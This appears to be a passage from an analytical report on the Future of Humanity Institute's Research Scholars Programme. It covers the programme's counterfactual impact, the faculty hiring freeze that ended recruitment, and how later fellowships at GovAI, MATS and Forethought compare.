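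Biographies can also go out of date. *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*, a profile on the website of the Cambridge journal CJLPA, identifies two scholars who were not in the 2020 notice. Both came to FHI after first degrees at Cambridge, Moorhouse in philosophy and Righetti in economics. The journal created the profile in April 2025, a year after FHI had closed, but described both men as current research scholars.

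### What would have happened without the programme

The programme's effect is the difference between what its scholars did afterwards and what they would have done without it, and nobody can observe the latter. FHI also chose people partly because they already thought about the long-term future. Good selection would therefore have produced an impressive list of alumni even if the two years in Oxford had no effect on them.

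As a hypothetical example, if 15 of 19 scholars later work in the field but 12 would have done so anyway, the programme has added only three people to it. If six would have entered the field anyway, it has added nine, and if all 15 would have, it has added none. The list of alumni would be the same in each case.

The difference greatly affects the cost per person. Nineteen two-year contracts come to 38 years of salary. At the middle of the pay scale that FHI advertised for senior scholars, that is about £1.3 million, or more than £430,000 for each of the three additional people. The true salary bill was probably lower, because FHI presumably paid junior scholars less, but the figure leaves out staff, offices and travel. It also leaves out the value of anything scholars did during the two years.

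It also leaves out any improvement in the work of the 12 who would have entered the field anyway. If the programme made each of them 25% more effective, that would be worth as much as three more people entering the field. FHI was trying to improve people's judgement about what to work on, so much of the benefit could have been of this kind. It is also the hardest kind to see from outside, because a job title doesn't show whether someone chose a better project.

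When CSET hired Acharya, it presumably turned down someone else who wanted the job. The field therefore gained only the difference between him and the next-best candidate, which might have been large or close to nothing. This matters less for someone like Gooen, who ran his own organisation and did not take a place that another applicant would have filled.

### What the known careers suggest

Daniel is a fairly clear example of someone who would have been in the field anyway, because he had worked for an effective altruism organisation since 2016, two years before the programme began. The programme may have changed what he did, and he later helped to run it.

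Nelson's earlier career suggests that she, too, had chosen her field before she came to FHI. She had been a doctor in Australia, working on biosecurity and communicable disease, and had advised the World Health Organization and an American commission on biological defence. The programme therefore deserves little credit for her interest in the subject. It may have helped her rise faster, since she was co-leading a research team by the end of her two years, and it put her in Britain, where she later worked on policy.

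Prunkl's case is less clear. In *Carina Prunkl*, a Future of Life Institute profile from her time at FHI, she said she first became interested in AI by asking how the brain works and whether machines could be conscious. She then came to think AI's effects on society were more urgent and that researchers were neglecting some of them. After her PhD, she decided to work on those effects full-time, which took her to FHI.

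So the programme did not give her the idea of changing subject, but she still needed an employer who would pay for the change. A department with a job in the ethics of AI would usually prefer someone who had already published on it, and Prunkl's degrees were in other subjects. FHI paid her while she built up a record, and her next job was in the new field. She might have found another way in, but the programme may plausibly have made the difference. It is harder to make that case for Daniel.

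How much the programme can be credited for Acharya's job at CSET depends partly on when he joined FHI. If he spent the summer of 2019 at CSET before becoming a scholar, CSET already knew his work when it later hired him, and might well have done so without his year in Oxford. If he was a scholar first, the programme may have helped him get the summer post that led to the job. His degree was in physics, so either the FHI post or the summer at CSET could have been his way into AI policy.

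Gooen spent part of his time at FHI building a forecasting platform, and his new institute continued in the same area. Few university posts would have let him write software instead of papers. But he raised money from a private fund as soon as he left, and perhaps could have done so two years earlier.

These are guesses about five people, based on a few lines of biography each, but they suggest that where FHI had any influence, it came more from paying for a change people already wanted to make, or helping them advance faster, than from persuading them to care about its subjects.

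### What scholars thought they had gained

Scholars know best what other offers they had, so their opinions deserve some weight. In the answers Hadshar collected, one scholar called joining the best career decision they could have made at the time, and credited the money, institution and community that had helped them into a new field. Prunkl's career shows that the programme could work in this way.

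Another scholar thought it unlikely that a job elsewhere would have allowed them so much time for their own projects on improving the future of civilisation. This is easy to believe, but it concerns the two years of the contract, not what came after them.

The scholar who felt the programme had done much more for their personal growth and "soft skills" than for their career or altruistic impact found this somewhat ironic. Their answer deserves attention because they had little to gain from it, and it would have been more polite to tell the programme's manager that it had greatly helped their work. They were not complaining, since the question was about what they liked most. Such growth may still have an effect later, but they had seen little sign of one by then.

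Most of the other benefits scholars mentioned were contacts and ideas. One had met "a dozen of my favorite people" through the programme. Contacts can lead to jobs years later, so opinions from August 2020 are of limited use. Hadshar wrote that the size of the programme's later value was still quite uncertain, and that the first scholars' plans were the best information available.

One reader of her post, who worked with several scholars, predicted that after five years alumni would see the programme as a prestigious line on a CV, especially for anyone going into policy or academic work outside effective altruism. They would also value the time it had given them to broaden their horizons and test whether they enjoyed a kind of work, and a useful network that would grow as the programme did.

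Five years have now passed, and the network is probably smaller than the reader expected, because the last part of the prediction assumed that FHI would keep recruiting new cohorts. The biographies of Acharya, Prunkl and Nelson offer a crude check on prestige. CSET mentioned Acharya's time as a research scholar when he had just left FHI, but AI Frontiers left it out in 2025. Utrecht's account of Prunkl's career goes back to the Institute for Ethics in AI and doesn't mention FHI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience mentioned that Nelson had co-led FHI's biosecurity team, but not that she had been a scholar.

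Short biographies usually list only recent or senior jobs, so these omissions don't show that the programme was useless on a CV. It may have helped scholars most with their next application, after which the new job mattered more. An outsider could easily miss that benefit today.

Sandberg was more confident, writing in 2024 that FHI's junior researchers had "gone on to great things" and formed an impressive alumni network. He knew many of them personally and could judge their work. But he was writing about junior researchers in general, not only those on the programme, and he did not compare them with similar people who had never worked at FHI.

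### How economists test early-career funding

Comparing people who won a place with those who did not would exaggerate the benefit, because the winners were probably better to begin with. Economists can avoid this problem when reviewers score every applicant and a funder supports those above a cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, since a slightly different panel might have ranked them in the opposite order. If those just above it do clearly better in later years, the funding is the most likely reason. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, because the researcher looks for a sudden jump in results at the cutoff.

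Funders sometimes pass over someone above the line or make an exception for someone below it, so the researcher has to adjust the result. In an invented example, crossing the line raises the chance of a fellowship from 20% to 80%, and people just above it go on to publish 0.6 more papers on average than people just below it. Only 60 in every 100 people get a fellowship because they crossed the line, so the effect of a fellowship is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one more paper.

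Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this approach in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011). They studied successful and unsuccessful applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%, which implies that similar applicants without one published about five papers. An ordinary statistical comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants gave much the same result.

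In a companion study, the two economists looked at the NIH's standard research grants, which were worth about $1.7 million each. These also led to about one more publication in five years, but the increase was only 7%, because the applicants already published much more. Jacob and Lefgren's explanation for the small effect was that scientists who are turned down for one grant often find another. The research scholarships would likewise have made little difference if rejected applicants soon found similar work elsewhere.

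A count of papers is a poor measure of what FHI wanted. A later study by Misty Heggeness and colleagues used a closer measure, whether the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships helped people build independent careers in federally funded research. *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the study's aim as learning what works in developing scientific talent. The study found that the fellowships made such careers more likely.

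Research elsewhere is less encouraging. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared young medical researchers in Russia who won a presidential grant with applicants who did not. The winners' article and citation counts rose no more than those of the other applicants. Combining the Russian results with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, but the author did not think the grants had caused it.

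The author's explanation was that young scientists who already publish a lot tend to pull further ahead as they mature. If one researcher goes from four papers a year to six while another goes from two to three, both have increased their output by half, but the gap between them has widened from two papers to three. If the first researcher won a grant along the way, the grant will seem to have produced the extra paper. The same problem arises with FHI's scholars, because the institute chose people who were already doing well and could expect them to keep improving.

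*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* found only a limited number of studies on how a postdoctoral job affects a career, with mixed results. Longer postdoctoral posts were not associated with better academic jobs, and biomedical scientists who took a postdoctoral post earned less over their lifetimes than those who skipped it. One study found that women were more likely to win an NIH grant later if their mentor had a stronger citation record. Good mentors may attract good postdocs, but the finding is consistent with the complaints of scholars who wanted more senior specialists around them.

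If the programme resembled ordinary early-career funding, it probably had a modest effect on each scholar's output, perhaps 20% or less. But the resemblance is imperfect, because nearly everyone who applies for an NIH fellowship already works in biomedicine and will probably stay there for some years whether they win or not. A scholar who used FHI to change subject had more to gain, since they might otherwise have made a career in a different field.

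### Why FHI could not run the same test

FHI admitted too few people for such a comparison, nine in one round and ten in the next. In each round, perhaps two or three successful applicants were close to the funding line, with as many just below it, and nobody could separate the programme's effect from chance differences among ten or twelve people.

Comparing all 19 scholars with 19 people who had nearly got in would not have helped much. In the hypothetical example, 15 of the 19 scholars (79%) work in the field, against 12 of the 19 others (63%). Even if the comparison group showed perfectly what the scholars would have done without the programme, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point difference would run from about −13 to 44 percentage points. The result would be compatible with a programme that drove people away from the field and with one that greatly increased the number working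 in it.

FHI would have needed about 125 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Recruiting that many scholars would have taken 13 rounds at nine or ten a round. The NIH studies can find small effects because the agency funds so many scientists every year.

Counting people in the field also treats them all as equally important, which few at FHI would have accepted. One scholar described in Hadshar's post was studying the claim that a few activities produce most of the good that people do. If 18 of 19 scholars each achieve one unit of good and the other achieves 50, the average is 3.6, but without that person it is 1. A test based on total impact would mostly measure which group happened to include the exceptional person, so it would need even more people than a test based on job titles.

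FHI did make some private comparisons between scholars and people who had nearly joined. With such small numbers, these were probably most useful as individual stories, which can still be informative. *Evaluation of the Future Leaders Fellowships scheme* (Motsi-Omoijiade, Francombe and colleagues, 2024), a study of a much larger British scheme for early-career researchers, drew on interviews with unsuccessful applicants as well as fellows, hosts and managers. It assessed how well the scheme ran, not how much difference it made. But rejected applicants can also describe what they did instead, which a list of alumni doesn't show.

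The few people who turned down a place at FHI might have been the most revealing to interview, because they had passed the same selection as the scholars. They would still have been an imperfect comparison, since people who decline an offer often have a better one. FHI could have made all such interviews more reliable by asking applicants, before choosing between them, what they would do if rejected. After two happy years in Oxford, a scholar may sincerely believe that they would never have found their field alone, and they could check that belief against the plan they wrote when they applied.

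## Why recruitment stopped

FHI chose its third cohort in autumn 2020 and never recruited a fourth. Around the time it was choosing the third, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring, and every scholar was a university employee. FHI had money for more scholars and plenty of applicants.

### When the freeze began

Sandberg writes that the faculty froze hiring and fundraising from 2020. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter from his book about people who try to prevent catastrophes, dates the freeze to late 2020 and adds that FHI could not take on new research scholars. In an online discussion, a researcher who worked at FHI from October 2021 to January 2023 gave two later dates for the start, early 2021 and late 2021.

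The disagreement probably comes from the gap between a job offer and a first day at work. This researcher thought their offer had come in late 2020, most of a year before they started, and believed they were among the last people to join. The end of hiring would be dated to around the end of 2020 by offers, but to late 2021 by arrivals. FHI also negotiated a few brief breaks in the freeze, which make the end of hiring harder to date. Late 2020 is the best date for the faculty's decision.

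Ough says the freeze came as a shock to FHI, though some of its staff had foreseen it. In 2019 they had listed possible threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggestions concerned trouble with the university's administration, and some mentioned a hiring freeze.

### What happened to the third cohort

Nobody has published a list of who took up the third cohort's posts, which were due to start in spring 2021. The former employee recalled that the programme tried to recruit a new cohort in January 2021 and could not. This was probably a fourth cohort, because FHI had planned the third cohort's interviews for October 2020 and expected to hold another round in 2021. The employee might instead have been referring to the third cohort, in which case the faculty may have refused contracts to people FHI had picked in the autumn.

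Two pieces of evidence suggest that some of the people chosen in 2020 did start. The faculty honoured at least one offer from around that time, the former employee's. Open Philanthropy also recommended money for new scholars in 2020 and a larger sum in 2021, which would have been odd if the first had brought in no one. Neither is conclusive, since the faculty may have treated scholars differently and the foundation may have expected the freeze to end soon.

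Fin Moorhouse may have belonged to this cohort. Ough writes that Moorhouse worked alongside Toby Ord for two years, the length of a full contract, but doesn't say when Moorhouse arrived.

Going by the length of their contracts, the 2019 cohort would have finished around autumn 2021, and anyone who started in spring 2021 around spring 2023. With an extension or a late start, a scholar could have stayed until FHI closed. According to the former employee, the programme mostly stopped when Cotton-Barratt left in mid-2021. If so, the third cohort had only a few months of the organised support that earlier scholars received.

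### Money was not the limit

In May 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended two grants to pay for future scholars. They totalled £1,298,023 ($1,586,224 at the time), according to *Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy's public record of the award. That would have covered almost 19 two-year salaries at the middle of the pay scale FHI had advertised for senior scholars, about as many as the programme had needed for its first two cohorts combined. Even if pensions, taxes and overheads had doubled the cost of each scholar, the grants would have paid for nine people, one more than FHI planned to take.

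Open Philanthropy later recommended another $3,121,861 over two years, through the university, for FHI's early-career research programmes. Open Philanthropy lists the two awards separately, under almost identical names, and dates the larger one to 2021. The former employee dated it to April of that year. In dollars, it was almost twice as large as the 2020 grants, although FHI could presumably spend part of it on other junior researchers.

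A grant through the university in 2021 is hard to reconcile with a fundraising freeze that began in 2020. The faculty may have made an exception, or the university may never have accepted all the money. In early 2023 the former employee wrote that the programme had not been able to bring in new scholars since the April recommendation. The 2020 grants may have paid for a third cohort, but the 2021 grant cannot have paid for many new scholars, if any. Neither the foundation nor FHI has said whether the rest of the money supported existing staff, went back to the foundation or stayed in a university account.

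In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg says a large part of it remained unspent, and he blames the hiring freezes and the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring. So FHI was already struggling to hire before anyone formally stopped it from hiring.

Open Philanthropy also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*, an entry in an online database of grants, dates the recommendation to November 2021, about a year into the freeze. The charity could pay for some kinds of help, but it could not appoint anyone to a university post.

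### How the programme depended on the university

FHI could choose whom to hire, but unlike an independent charity with a grant, it relied on faculty staff to process the appointment. It also had to fit the salary into Oxford's pay structure, so it couldn't use its wealth to offer better terms. It could still find people willing to accept low pay. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who came to FHI as an unpaid intern, doing chores such as restocking the coffee machine, and later became a junior administrator on a salary that university rules kept very low.

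The rules also affected whom FHI could hire. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for someone whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. If it was easier to employ a young biologist on a two-year contract than an established one, FHI would have tended to grow by adding junior researchers. This may help explain why some scholars found too few senior specialists there.

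Even small transactions took a lot of work. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. One of FHI's administrators jokingly defined a unit of effort, the Oxford, as the work of reading and writing that many emails. A cohort of ten scholars meant ten appointments, some with visas, and ten departures two years later.

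The delays could stop a project. Jan Kulveit had to give up expanding his COVID-19 forecasting project, which he had hoped would warn the world about a possible second wave. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he would have used it to hire outside software engineers. He told Ough that the university processed grants on a different timescale from the crisis, and he began to worry that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied.

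The freeze did far more damage to FHI, which relied on short contracts, than a two-year freeze would do to a department of permanent lecturers. Sandberg explains that the university found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI appointed people for two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of the contracts. This let it take chances on unusual candidates, as the programme did, but it also meant that FHI had to keep hiring to stay the same size. If a programme has two overlapping cohorts of ten and can't recruit, it has ten scholars after a year and none after two.

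By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size, partly because of the freeze and partly because its largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and become an independent organisation. FHI's senior staff discussed taking the whole institute out of the university too, or moving it into a college or the Faculty of Physics, but they valued their connection with Oxford and were reluctant to leave. If the institute had left, the research scholars would have had to give up university posts, with the visa support FHI had advertised, for jobs at a new charity.

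### Who or what was to blame

Every former employee Ough interviewed for his article believed the freeze and related measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. Several said relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. Some staff also suspected the faculty of sabotaging the proposed move to physics.

Bostrom said FHI's culture clashed with the faculty's because the faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every 40 years, whereas FHI wanted to change direction quickly. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the faculty wanted papers that other philosophers would cite, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". Many of the scholars' forum posts, software projects and summer schools would have counted for little by the faculty's standard.

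These accounts explain why the faculty might have disliked FHI, but they don't show that the faculty set out to destroy it. Ough cites no document recording such an intention, and people whose workplace is closing may interpret delays caused by administrators' workload as hostility.

Much of the evidence against FHI comes from its own staff. Sandberg admits that the institute didn't put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. Several times it badly misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run FHI in its earlier years, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, which left the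 faculty to pay the monthly bill.

None of this seems serious enough to justify stopping a research institute from hiring, but an administrator who has to chase a group about forms and phone bills will be less willing to help it. FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to suggest to the vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this had gone down badly.

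Another explanation is that the programme itself was one of the causes. After FHI closed, a commenter on an internet forum passed on gossip that the trouble came largely from attempts to expand the institute through the AI governance team and the Research Scholars Programme. Both had involved hiring many junior people, which the commenter said the university disliked. Another commenter replied that this was misleading, or at best a small part of the explanation. Neither gave any evidence, so their comments alone are weak support for either view.

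But the numbers make the idea plausible. The first two cohorts overlapped for about a year, and the scholars made up almost half of the institute if FHI's peak of around 40 staff includes them. Within about two years the programme had added nearly 20 employees to a philosophy faculty. Most of them were probably not philosophers, and their contracts would soon expire. Sandberg's remark about limited capacity for hiring also fits this explanation, and he had no obvious reason to make excuses for the faculty.

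Some people have objected to FHI's research rather than its administration. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter sympathised with Oxford because they thought FHI's work had drifted into activism, citing Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis's proposal for a national institute for biological security. Another commenter thought the paper was unlikely to have caused offence, since social scientists regularly publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial.

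### What the Global Priorities Institute shows

FHI's neighbour, the Global Priorities Institute, belonged to the same faculty and had some of the same funders. According to the former employee, it kept hiring after FHI no longer could. This counts strongly against one innocent explanation, that FHI was caught in a general hiring freeze during the pandemic. A freeze across the faculty or university should have stopped both institutes, and a shortage of university money would not explain why FHI was treated more harshly, since it relied heavily on outside donations.

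The comparison also makes it unlikely that the faculty objected to longtermism or to money from effective altruists as such. The Global Priorities Institute employed William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and studied some of the same questions as FHI, but Ough describes it as less zany and "more academically legible", meaning that other academics could more easily recognise its work as research.

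The two institutes differed in too many ways for the comparison to identify the cause. The Global Priorities Institute had a different director and a more conventional style of research, and it may have been easier to administer. Its success is consistent with the faculty being hostile to Bostrom, but also with the faculty being frustrated by late forms. However, it shows that an institute with similar interests could work within the faculty's rules, so FHI's difficulties were not an inevitable result of studying the long-term future at Oxford.

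Growth and bad relations probably combined to stop recruitment. By 2020 FHI needed more from the faculty's administrators than they could easily provide, and it had few friends there who might have found a way to provide it. This would explain the timing even if nobody planned to close FHI, though it doesn't rule out such a plan.

When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the short statement it had issued on FHI's closure, which gave no reason for the closure and did not mention the freeze or the scholars. The statement said that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such consideration. It also recognised FHI's important contribution and said the university expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. The former employee recalled that the faculty had also formally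 reviewed FHI in early 2022, but never heard the outcome. The findings might show what the faculty thought had gone wrong.

### Cotton-Barratt's resignation

Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme, resigned in August 2021, less than three years after its first scholars arrived. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of the institute's allies. He later showed it to Ough, who found the tone gentle but the criticism serious.

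Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership. But he wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The former employee remembered a senior colleague blaming FHI's inability to hire or raise money on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty" in a resignation letter from the same month, almost certainly Cotton-Barratt's.

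This letter is some of the best evidence that FHI shared the blame. Cotton-Barratt had watched the freeze stop his own programme and might naturally have blamed only the faculty. He also wrote at the time, whereas most of Ough's other witnesses were looking back after FHI had closed. But he was writing to Bostrom, who he thought could fix the problem, so he had reason to concentrate on what Bostrom could change.

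The letter eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and attributed it to an effective altruist culture of extreme openness. He said the letter had set FHI back administratively by about a year. It can't have caused the freeze, which was already at least seven months old, but he may be right that it prolonged it, since it gave the faculty a senior insider's account of FHI's poor management. Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had written the letter hoping to help FHI become the best version of itself, and that Bostrom had done a great job of building the institute.

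Sandberg partly agrees with the criticism. He says FHI needed a more formal structure as it grew, and somewhat failed to develop one without creating new bureaucracy or neglecting delegation. This harmed the programme more than it would have harmed a senior philosopher. Ord or Bostrom could keep writing while the institute shrank, but a new cohort needed someone to obtain contracts, find supervisors and arrange meetings.

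The programme seems to have had no formal end. The Future of Humanity Institute's web page for prospective staff, *Open Positions at FHI*, described the two-year posts and offered a newsletter that would announce the next openings. FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022.

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024. Bostrom said the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and that the closure was unrelated to an offensive email he wrote in 1996, which became public in January 2023. The email can't explain the end of recruitment, because the freeze began more than two years before the email became public.

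## How later fellowships train researchers differently

FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI now has its own research scholars, and their programme is the closest in design to FHI's among the routes open in 2026. Other organisations have moved further from the FHI model. The largest scheme described here lasts 12 weeks, and its mentors often choose what newcomers work on.

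### GovAI's posts and fellowships

GovAI pays its scholars a salary for a year and gives them wide freedom to choose projects, according to *Research Scholar*, its 2026 page for applicants. They can do research, advise policymakers or start something new. Past scholars have helped to define technical AI governance, which is technical work on problems such as how to evaluate AI systems or track the chips they need. Scholars have also gone on secondment to governments and launched an organisation that arranges dialogues between countries on AI governance. GovAI says that some of its most successful scholars spent most of their time on applied work. FHI's scholars could also do this.

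GovAI gives its scholars a one-year contract, half as long as FHI's, and does not renew it, though scholars can apply for longer posts. Each scholar has a supervisor, a second mentor and a research manager, and typically meets the supervisor every week or two. At FHI, a scholar who took no project cycles could go without a supervisor for most of the two years.

GovAI has no educational requirements and pays applicants for the work test, but it expects some familiarity with AI governance, some expertise in a relevant subject and a convincing explanation of how the job would help the applicant have a large impact. Someone undecided between AI and pandemics would find that explanation hard to write, and FHI had wanted such people. GovAI's scholars in London typically earn £75,000 to £95,000, more than twice what FHI advertised for senior scholars in 2019. Prices have risen much less than that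 since.

GovAI's seasonal fellowships last three months. Fellows on the research track choose their own topic, but they have only two weeks to explore the field before they settle on a proposal with their supervisor's advice, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. They receive £12,000 and work in London. The Washington version paid $21,000 in 2026 but, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, was open only to people who already had the right to work in the United States.

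GovAI runs a separate track for people who want experience in policy or management, in which GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the project. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists the British government's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Cassidy Nelson's later employer, among the partners in summer 2026. Fellows have written memos on policies under discussion, designed training for policymakers and managed projects. They learn from people who deal with government, though most of them don't work inside it.

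### MATS

MATS is a non-profit that trains people in AI safety, security and governance, mainly in Berkeley and London. Its winter 2027 round offers 12 weeks of full-time research with a mentor. Fellows receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. They also get a budget for computing power, which can reach $16,000 a month on technical projects. FHI's scholars had little need for such a budget, since many of them worked with books and whiteboards.

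How much a fellow gets to choose depends on the mentor. Applicants first apply to broad tracks and then to streams, each of which consists of one or more mentors with their own research agenda. The arrangements in MATS's *Autumn 2026* vary widely:

- In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the fellow to decide how to pursue it.
- In a stream run by staff of the AI company Anthropic, mentors and fellows pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences and receive an assignment.
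- One biosecurity mentor lets fellows choose almost anything within his subject, provided he agrees that the project is useful and feasible. They can spend the first week trying several ideas.

Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when they get stuck. Fellows normally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end.

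Most MATS fellows continue after the initial 12 weeks. MATS pays for extensions of six to 12 months, and when it advertised the next round, it reported that 75 of the 98 fellows in one 2025 cohort had continued. A fellow with the longest extension spends nearly 15 months in research, longer than a GovAI scholar does.

### Longer and freer posts

Forethought, a research non-profit with offices in Oxford and Berkeley, studies how society can prepare for AI systems far more capable than people. Forethought's *Careers* compares the style and focus of its work with FHI's. Rose Hadshar, who managed FHI's programme, is now a researcher at Forethought. She wrote an article on AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, a former FHI scholar.

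Forethought gives less freedom to beginners than FHI did. In its 2025 recruitment round, it wanted its more junior research fellows to start by working with senior colleagues and to spend 20% to 50% of their time on their own ideas, according to Forethought's *(Senior) Research Fellow*. Senior fellows lead their own research but need a strong record of original work to be hired. Openings are also rare. In August 2026, Forethought listed one operations job and invited expressions of interest.

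Beginners can also study macrostrategy through MATS, which is shorter. Forethought's researchers, who describe themselves as generalists, mentor MATS fellows on the subject, according to MATS's *Forethought*.

In August 2026 MATS announced a second scheme, the Residency, for up to 30 people a year. It lasts between six months and two years, and MATS designed it so that researchers could take risks without fearing an unusual result. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes one of its tracks, Anchor, as a path for staff researchers. Residents on this track spend one or two years on a long-term problem, with wide latitude over the direction of their work.

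This MATS residency comes closer to FHI's two years than any of the short fellowships, but it is for experienced researchers who can show that they have steered a research programme. MATS also tries to keep residents from losing direction. Staff review Anchor residents' work every 12 weeks, about as often as an FHI scholar met their advisory board. After the first 12 weeks, residents also check in with a colleague every fortnight. Applicants to the Incubation track, which is for people founding a new research agenda or organisation, have to say what would make them stop or change course in the first 90 days. Such a rule would have helped the FHI scholars who couldn't tell whether to abandon a stalled project.

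| | FHI's programme | GovAI Research Scholar | GovAI Winter Fellowship (research) | MATS fellowship | MATS Residency (Anchor) | Forethought research fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 2 years | 1 year | 3 months | 12 weeks, often with 6–12 more months | 1–2 years | No end date stated; visits of 3–12 months |
| **Pay** | £32,236–£36,609 a year (senior grade, 2019) | £75,000–£95,000 a year in London | £12,000 in total | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Not stated | £80,000–£105,000 a year in the UK |
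| **Intake** | 9, then 10 | Not stated | Not stated | About 120 per cohort | Up to 30 a year across three tracks | Not stated |
| **Who chooses the project** | Scholar | Scholar | Fellow, with a supervisor's advice | Mentor, fellow or both | Resident | Mostly joint choice with senior staff |
| **Supervision** | Adviser every two weeks; supervisor for some projects | Supervisor every week or two | Named supervisor | Mentor for at least an hour a week | Review every 12 weeks | Weekly meeting with the director |
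| **Host** | University of Oxford | GovAI | GovAI | MATS | MATS | Forethought |
| **Expected output** | One useful major project in the second year | Research, advice, events or a new organisation | Report, article or blog post | Research plan and final presentation | Substantial body of work others can review | Research, mostly reports |

None of the current hosts is a university, so they can hire without a faculty's approval. But FHI's scholars held Oxford titles, which may have impressed employers who had never heard of effective altruism.

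### An applicant with no settled topic

Suppose Leila has a first degree in economics, writes decent code and reads about epidemics for fun. She can't decide between AI policy, biosecurity and forecasting.

At FHI she could have spent one six-week project cycle on each of the three subjects in her first year and had 28 of her 46 working weeks left. She might have found forecasting dull, liked biosecurity but been unable to judge the biology, and got on best with AI policy. In her second year she could have written a long report on AI policy, knowing why she had chosen it and having practised dropping a project for a better one.

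She might also have drifted. Several people would each have seen part of her work, so perhaps nobody could have written her a detailed reference until the major project. If she had realised by Christmas that AI policy suited her, she might have done better to leave and work with specialists in it, which FHI allowed.

At MATS, Leila would have to commit much sooner. She could apply to as many tracks as she liked, but would have to accept a place in one stream. Say she joined a biosecurity mentor who offered her a short list of projects. Within 12 weeks she would have spent at least 12 hours with someone who knew the subject, finished a piece of research, and learned whether she enjoyed research. Her mentor could then tell an employer how she worked.

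She would know much less about whether the question was worth asking, because someone else had put it on the list. She would also have learned nothing about AI policy. If she does well, the obvious next step is an extension with the same mentor, followed by a job in the same subject. She might spend years in biosecurity because she happened to pick it on an application form, although in principle she could change subject after three months.

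Leila could instead do several short fellowships in different subjects. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, found that about one in five had done at least one other fellowship. For example, it counts 13 links between GovAI's fellowships and those of ERA, a programme in Cambridge. Three fellowships would give her as much variety as three FHI project cycles, with a specialist mentor each time.

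But she would have to win a place each time. MATS made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants (5.5%) for summer 2026, so a person with average chances would need about 18 applications for each offer. She might also have to move house three times and live on savings between fellowships. FHI's scholars applied once and then had two years' income, which was most valuable to people who couldn't afford gaps in pay.

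Leila's choice depends on what she is unsure about. In 12 weeks with a good mentor, she should find out whether she can do research. She will learn much less about which problem is worth her next ten years if someone else has chosen the project.

### What the alumni figures show

MATS has published the most about its alumni. In 2024 it reported a survey of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, 72 people replied, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The most recent cohort had finished about a year before MATS published the results, and the first more than two years before.

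So about 56 of roughly 157 alumni were known to be working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were working on it, to 90%, if all of them were.

MATS now advertises a single rate, the share of its alumni working in AI safety or security. When it recruited for autumn 2026, it put the rate at 80% of those who had graduated before 2025. In its next call for applications, the figure was 75% of those who had graduated before 2026. MATS says it had 446 fellows in total by about the start of 2026, so 75% would be around 335 people.

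The lower figure does not show that alumni are leaving. It covers people who finished more recently, some of whom may still have been looking for work. Others may have been on a MATS extension, and MATS does not say whether it counts them as working in the field. It also does not give a response rate or explain how it traced people.

A further survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents. The response rate was 28% if MATS sent the survey to all 446 fellows, and higher if it went to fewer. The results appear in an analysis of the fellowship's selection process, which is apparently by MATS but is not on its main website. The analysis includes the caveat that people who had done well were more likely to respond. Its figures are also inconsistent, with 83% to 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations in the table but 50% to 80% or more in the text.

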